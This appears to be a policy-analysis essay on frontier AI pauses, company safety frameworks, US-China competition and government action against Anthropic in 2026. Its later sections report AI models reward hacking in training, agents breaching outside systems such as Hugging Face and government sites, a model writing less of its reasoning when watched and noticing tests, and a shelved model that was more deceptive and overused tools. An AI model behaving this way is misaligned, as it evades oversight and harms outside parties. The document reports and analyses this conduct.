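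In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Under the clause, OpenAI could lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

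The last condition limits how far a race to the bottom could go. Two companies with this clause couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain the more careful of the two. But a third company without such a clause could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. The reasoning also assumes that OpenAI's safeguards matter less once a rival's dangerous model is available. That is plausible for misuse, since an attacker can pick the least protected model, but much less so for a model that escapes its developer's control.

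### From a promise to pause to a promise to match

Anthropic's policy changed more. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. If Anthropic's models got ahead of its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* called the original policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

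The promise always had an exception, which became broader over time. Williams and Freund describe the change in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was likely to cause a global catastrophe very soon and AI could help to stop it. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic said it would then also press the American government to act.

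Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Previously, as Williams and Freund explain, it started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and has a separate, more demanding list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting model weights against theft by the most capable states, for example, is now only on the industry list.

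Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

#### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the company's main argument against pausing alone. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

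The claim about pace fits the evidence on how close the leading companies are. The claim about safety research is less convincing, because a company that stopped training new models could still study its existing ones and other developers' open-weight models. It might, however, miss problems that appear only in more capable systems.

Any company can justify continuing by arguing that its rivals would continue even if it stopped. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reason this way, all three continue, even if they all would have preferred to stop together.

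In its announcement, Anthropic also admitted that parts of the old policy had worked badly. Its capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies end.

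Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the results were too uncertain to make a strong case. Governments had been slow to act anyway. Some of the strongest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that its highest security level for model weights was not achievable at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies.

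Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to overlook danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's current promises about competitors are in Appendix A of the policy. In mid-November, the latest version on Anthropic's policy page was 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The appendix has the same three scenarios as in February. They mostly concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

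| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own precautions for such models are at least as good as theirs |
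| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's promise to pause if it is ahead lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic would use its lead for safety work and then resume development, whether or not that work was finished.

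Anthropic's recommendations for the industry set a demanding standard for models that can automate AI research. A developer should make a strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that neither employees with full access nor users backed by the most capable states could use or steal it to cause one.

Appendix A doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so Anthropic has no duty to delay in the situation that is most dangerous according to the race models. It also has no duty to delay when it is uncertain about its rivals, because one of its two promises to delay requires clear evidence that no rival is close and the other requires strong evidence that every rival is careful. Under the old policy, by contrast, Anthropic usually added safeguards when it wasn't sure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

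Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles a stag hunt, in which a company stops if it is confident that the others will. But the promise applies only when all the relevant competitors are careful. If OpenAI improved its precautions and xAI didn't, OpenAI couldn't count on Anthropic to delay in return.

#### Whether the promises applied in November 2026

Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research crossed if AI capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold.

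*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American regulators on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. The day before, it had published a safety document saying that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold itself.

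Anthropic may have been late to notice that its models had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that they had already done so by mid-July. Zinner reports METR's calculation that Anthropic's private figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

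If Anthropic expected to have a highly capable model soon, it met half of the condition for delaying as the leader, but it almost certainly lacked the other half, clear evidence that no competitor was close. OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic by the middle of the month. Freedom Bunker notes that Google's Logan Kilpatrick had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company. Amodei thought that the leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart.

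Anthropic can still delay when Appendix A doesn't require it to. According to its policy page, a revision in April 2026 made explicit that the company could pause whenever it thought appropriate. Version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The six-week delay in November is better explained by this freedom than by any of the three promises, and Amodei described the steps Anthropic had taken as voluntary and unilateral. Rivals can't plan around an optional delay as they can around a required one, because Anthropic may decide not to delay.

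The policy also makes it harder for Anthropic's managers to use competitors as an excuse. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. When the risk from the industry as a whole is high, Anthropic must also publish how its models and precautions compare with its competitors' and what it gains by continuing. The approval requirement gives the trust a formal say when competitive pressure is strongest, though refusing would be a much bigger step than anything the trust has done publicly so far.

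### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They worried that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. A risk report that discloses a high risk but justifies the release won't get the same attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

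They compared three choices. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred the third, which was to drop the promise openly and explain why.

They still thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the most capable models. They also said that if competition was the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay partly answers that by proposing a law that would include speed limits on AI development.

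Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on. He was glad the company had admitted in advance that it wouldn't keep them, but he thought the change would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. In a second post, he described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

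The dispute continued in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt what Anthropic stood for, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The list included version 3 and a remark from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls.

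Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on which version of its policy people relied on. Anyone who read the policy closely after October 2024 could have known that Anthropic might lower its safeguards because of its rivals. People who relied on the 2023 version have a stronger complaint, because its only exception was for an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund note that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

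If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, the change makes little difference to how rivals behave, because they would have continued even if Anthropic had paused. It matters more in a stag hunt, where each company's choice depends on how far it trusts the others. For example, a rival that puts the risk of disaster at 50% and the chance that Anthropic will stop at 70% should be willing to stop too. If a broken promise lowers its estimate of that chance to 60%, the rival should continue, even though its estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

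## Competition between states and government power over companies

Many opponents of a slowdown argue that if an American company pauses AI development, China wins. For that to be right, Chinese developers would have to keep going and take the lead soon enough to matter, and their lead would have to be worse than the danger the pause avoided. Chinese developers probably would keep going. But a pause at one American company would leave other American companies in front, so the argument is much stronger against a joint American pause than against one board's decision to pause.

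### Whether Chinese developers would keep going

The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay gave little reason to expect restraint. The Global Times called the essay's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that China was less keen than American companies on joint pacing and suspected it could hamper Chinese developers, though the article quotes no Chinese official.

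Hyams (2026) makes the opposite case in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, is on the board of a political fundraising group that supports AI guardrails. Hyams points out that China already controls AI tightly, with rules to protect children, limits on deepfakes and a court ruling that companies can't replace workers with AI. In September the head of its Ministry of State Security argued that AI threatened Communist Party rule and called for more control. Hyams also expects Chinese companies to slow down if American ones do, because much of their progress comes from distilling American models.

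The rules Hyams lists suggest that Beijing could restrain its companies if it wanted to, which would matter for an agreement between the two governments. But the rules restrict how companies use AI, not how capable it may become, so they don't suggest that Beijing would respond to a pause at Anthropic. The point about distillation is stronger, but it holds only if all the leading American companies slow down.

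### Whether they could take the lead

Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. On the public evidence, OpenAI was about a week behind Anthropic in November 2026. If Anthropic had stopped then and OpenAI had continued at the same speed, the American lead over China would have shrunk by about a week.

A pause by Anthropic alone might help China a little more than that, because OpenAI might hurry less without Anthropic to compete with, and the leading American companies would lose one of their main sources of new methods. Nobody has measured these effects, but they would have to erase an American lead of about seven months before a Chinese company came out ahead.

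A pause by every leading American developer would be much riskier for the American lead. If Chinese developers need seven to nine months to catch up, a six-month joint pause would leave them one to three months short of today's frontier. If the pause lasted a year, they would reach that frontier three to five months before it ended and might move beyond it.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A government that believes it can catch up has less reason to accept limits that would keep it behind.

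### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

A joint pause could be worth the risk even if it might give China the lead. The following rough comparison of the two dangers uses invented numbers.

Suppose the risk of disaster is 30% if American developers race and 10% if they all pause to work on safety. Success is worth 1 if an American company leads and 1 − e if a Chinese company does, where e is enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The chance that the pause gives China the lead is k. For simplicity, the risk of disaster doesn't depend on who leads. Racing is then worth 0.7, and pausing is worth

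0.9 × (1 − k × e).

Pausing is better if k × e is below about 0.22, where k is the chance that pausing loses the lead and e is the share of the value lost if a Chinese developer succeeds instead of an American one. Someone who thinks a Chinese success would be half as good as an American one (e = 0.5) should accept up to a 44% chance of losing the lead, while someone who thinks it would be as bad as a disaster (e = 1) should accept up to 22%. Both limits would be lower if Chinese developers were more careless than American ones.

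If one company paused alone, k would be close to zero because the pause would have little effect on which country leads. But it would also do little to reduce the danger, because the company's American rivals would continue, so the risk wouldn't fall from 30% to 10%. Sceptics can make this objection without appealing to competition with China.

No measurement can settle the value of e. Amodei's view of authoritarian states implies a high value, and people who fear AI-assisted repression or military domination have good reason to agree. But the value of staying ahead also depends on what the leaders build. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. A loss of control in California could harm people in Shanghai, and vice versa.

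### How export controls change the argument

Export controls on chips can lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer joint slowdown. Hyams cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute.

The Institute for Progress estimates that America's sixteenfold advantage in compute gives it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this by about 6.5 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if they all add equal time, each adds a little over three months. Selling China enough chips to cut the advantage to eightfold would then halve the remaining lead, from about 6.5 months to a little over three. This rough calculation suggests that chip policy could affect the time available for a slowdown more than any one company's decision.

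The Trump administration reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China while warning that, because of competition from China, America must not slow down. Hyams takes this as evidence that the warning is insincere. It may be, but it could still be correct, and selling China the chips makes that more likely.

### What the two governments did in autumn 2026

President Trump at first flatly rejected the calls to slow down. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early November, according to Reuters, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any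 form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Trump had become more willing to talk about the risks, but he still put the race with China first.

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical accounts of the resulting agreement from both governments. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next round due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

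Neither text limits what a developer may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Even the hotline needed more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which ones to share with each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. McGuire thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

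In November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

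The essay in Qiushi was not an offer to slow down. But if China's leaders share the fears in it, the race might be a stag hunt for them, meaning they would stop if they trusted the Americans to stop too. A hotline could help build that trust, though only slowly.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Governments affect companies by competing with each other, but they can also punish a company for what its board decides or order it to do something else. Anthropic faced both a punishment and an order of this kind in the first half of 2026.

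American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It thought that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

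On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

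Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company.

#### Whether a rival took the work

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the department may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but also claims three red lines, including the two Anthropic had defended. OpenAI argues that its red lines are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were because its models run only in the cloud, behind its own safety software, with OpenAI staff involved.

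The contract is less clear, because it bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance on 2 March, after the dispute became public. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater", according to a press account in the court record.

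Anthropic's rival OpenAI took the contract, but outsiders can't tell whether it will permit the two uses Anthropic refused. Anthropic's refusal may have led OpenAI to negotiate better terms, though OpenAI says the department never planned to use its tools for mass domestic surveillance.

DefenseScoop (2026) reported that on 1 May the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks. By June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* says it intended to finish by 30 September.

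#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws against it. In March, the California court suspended the measures. On 27 August, the judge there ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements, but that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the department could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the California case concerned a law about sabotage by an "adversary", while the law at issue in Washington also covers any person who might "otherwise manipulate"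 a product. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request because they were concerned that the ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C.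 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

#### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the government never carried out its threat to compel supply. The refusal was risky. Before the California court intervened, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Yet the Washington judges noted that its reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. Government agencies also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos because they wanted its cybersecurity capabilities. A less valuable company, or one with an ordinary product, might have fared worse.

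The refusal kept Claude out of two uses but didn't stop the military from buying AI elsewhere. A pause in training would have the same limit. The dispute is only indirect evidence about pausing, though, because Anthropic never stopped developing models and Hegseth's threat concerned a product the company already sold. Forcing a company to train a more capable model would go considerably further than that threat did.

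### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

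That evening, the software developer Willison (2026) ran a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The program lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the government's order arrived. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak found a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic obeyed the government, but argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

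The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government probably relied on a 2018 export control law, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence. The department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Using one to bar all foreign nationals worldwide from accessing a commercial AI model was unprecedented. Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the earlier dispute.

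Over the next two weeks, the government partly relaxed the order to allow a limited redeployment of Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a licence. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

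Anthropic could refuse the department's new terms in February and accept the consequences, because the department was a customer. It had no comparable choice in June, when it faced a legal order. The government did not need a new law, a public hearing or a vote by Anthropic's board to shut off the company's best models within hours. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process.

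The order still didn't move the frontier backwards. It restricted access to models that already existed and left rivals' products on sale. It may have slowed Anthropic's research by keeping foreign employees away from the models, but it didn't ban the company from training new ones. Stopping one company, even by government order, has the same weakness as a unilateral pause. But the Commerce Department, unlike any company's board, could have sent the same letter to OpenAI, Google and every other American developer that evening.

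## What happened when one company acted alone

Frontier developers have voluntarily held back models or stopped training several times since 2019. Each case roughly tests the sceptics' prediction that rivals won't wait. The relevant facts in each case are who decided, what the company held back and for how long, what its rivals did, and when someone else reached the same capability. Government-ordered shutdowns, such as the one in June 2026, don't count.

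### Models held back before 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company published only a small version because it was concerned about "malicious applications", as mtslive recalls in *OpenAI paces the frontier*. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

By then others had caught up. In August two recent graduates of Brown University trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and put it online. OpenAI had described its method in a paper, so reproducing the model took money and skill but didn't require a new idea. The staged release lasted nine months, but it kept a model of this kind from the public for only about six. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that its caution had worked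 or that the model had never been very dangerous.

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022. The company held Claude back, partly to do more safety testing and partly because it feared starting a race. Google was also keeping its chatbot, LaMDA, from the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the race started anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

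Anthropic's restraint postponed the chatbot boom by a few months at most. Two companies had held back, but a third, OpenAI, started the boom by releasing ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't need to see Claude to build ChatGPT, so Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back didn't slow it down.

OpenAI was holding back a stronger model, GPT-4, at the same time. According to mtslive, it delayed the release for seven months for alignment testing, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intended. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and rivals needed roughly another year to match it. Nobody else could have released such a model during the delay, so the public went without one for the full seven months. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model during that time, and the launch did a great deal to speed up the industry.

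In all of these cases, the company held back a finished model but continued its research, so the cases show only how long one company can keep a capability from the public.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to approved organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* compares this decision with OpenAI's caution in 2019.

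Anthropic's rival OpenAI had a similar model on general sale within five months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added strong protections against misuse. It may have had a comparable model internally months earlier, so Anthropic's lead was at most five months.

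The restriction gave the approved organisations some time to repair their software before such tools became common. That time was valuable even if the restriction did not affect the pace of AI. OpenAI later imposed a similar restriction on GPT-6 Cyber, limiting it to approved customers. It might have been following Anthropic, but a company with a dangerous hacking tool has reason to limit who can use it regardless of what its rivals do.

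#### Slowdowns that nobody announced

Anthropic also slowed some of its own work that spring but did not tell the public until 31 August, when it described these decisions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had begun reward hacking, or earning rewards in training without doing the task properly. For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model learned this and changed the training tasks.

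In April the company froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults and brought them back only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

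Two months after the freeze began, Anthropic took the record on Epoch's index with Fable 5, so it evidently stayed near the front despite the freeze. Repairing broken training tasks may even have improved its models. Rivals could hardly slow down in response to decisions they hadn't heard about.

### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026 after AI agents got past the limits set for them during tests or training. In several cases, the agents got into other organisations' computer systems.

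On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but it didn't give the dates. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July, so the two weeks probably fell between the attack on Hugging Face that month and the announcement. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while the company did smaller runs to test its safeguards. A significant number of other jobs also had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

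OpenAI's management made the decision. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The framework also requires safeguards during development, not only at release, for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, so its managers were partly following a rule they had already written.

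#### What the August pause cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of that burden will outlast the pause, because OpenAI now monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power this work needs, so a fixed amount of compute covers about 17% less of it (1/1.2 is about 0.83). If compute is what limits progress, the monitoring slows this work as much as a two-week pause every twelve weeks. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down*, points out that the 20% doesn't apply to everything OpenAI runs, so the effect on the whole company is smaller.

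Astra went on sale 16 days after the announcement. It scored 169 on Epoch's index, and no rival released a higher-scoring model until 9 November, more than two months later. If the pause delayed Astra's release by two weeks, it probably delayed the public frontier by about two weeks too, because the pause was shorter than Astra's lead. But mtslive reports that Altman implied the pause might not affect Astra's release, so the delay may have been smaller or zero. Rivals' unreleased models could also have been better than the ones they were selling.

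It is unclear whether the extra time made Astra safe. According to Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, about half the time the model could tell that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether the model was safe. Because OpenAI had paused by its own choice, it could also decide for itself when it had done enough, and it released the model anyway.

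#### What Anthropic was doing at the time

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). To outsiders, OpenAI seemed to have slowed while Anthropic had refused to. Heath suggested that Anthropic's safety work might be ahead of OpenAI's, that its internal models might be less capable, or that it might have seen warning signs that it hadn't discussed.

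On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its own incidents. Most of this training had resumed by then, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. The pause probably began before OpenAI had announced anything, since it lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of August. Anyone who described Anthropic in mid-August as the rival that carried on would have been at least partly wrong.

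The two companies slowed at about the same time, but not necessarily in response to each other. Both had just had similar accidents, and more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed an open letter in July asking for ways to slow development. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited the letter. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta was speeding up in the meantime.

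OpenAI's announcement might have influenced what Anthropic disclosed more than what it did. For two weeks, OpenAI had looked more careful than Anthropic, a reversal of their usual reputations. Nolan thought the companies seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

### Eleven days in September

In the next, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* also says the pause lasted 11 days.

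The full pause may have been shorter. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI first halted one training run and later decided to pause the others, along with any use of its most capable models with tools. Condon places the wider decision on or just after Friday 25 September, which would mean the full pause lasted about six days. OpenAI also abandoned the model from the halted run, even though training had correctly penalised its bad behaviour.

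Customers would barely have noticed the pause. OpenAI's change log for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) lists two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, added on 22 September, and a line of always-on agents called dots, added on 29 September. OpenAI could launch these because it had finished training the underlying models earlier.

According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI said in a 30 November essay that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often made such decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. The November launches give some idea of the disadvantage. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was about as good, on 17 November. If the 11-day pause delayed the launch by its full length, OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-6.2 Astra on 6 November, three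 days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

On that assumption, an 11-day pause delayed the public frontier by three days and kept OpenAI from being first. The real figures could easily differ, because OpenAI may have made up some of the lost time, and launch dates depend on marketing as well as research.

Rodriguez gives the usual rule that a company that pauses alone for a month loses about a month to its rivals. She expects the loss to be larger if a rival automates all of its AI research, since thousands of AI researchers could then do several months' work in that month. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day that one of its human researchers does.

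### The model OpenAI decided not to release

On Monday 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping to what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model was more persistent than earlier ones when a task became difficult, but Jain described a trade-off, since a model that never gives up is also more likely to do something it shouldn't.

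The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, also reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused. Altman described the decision as the normal course of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users.

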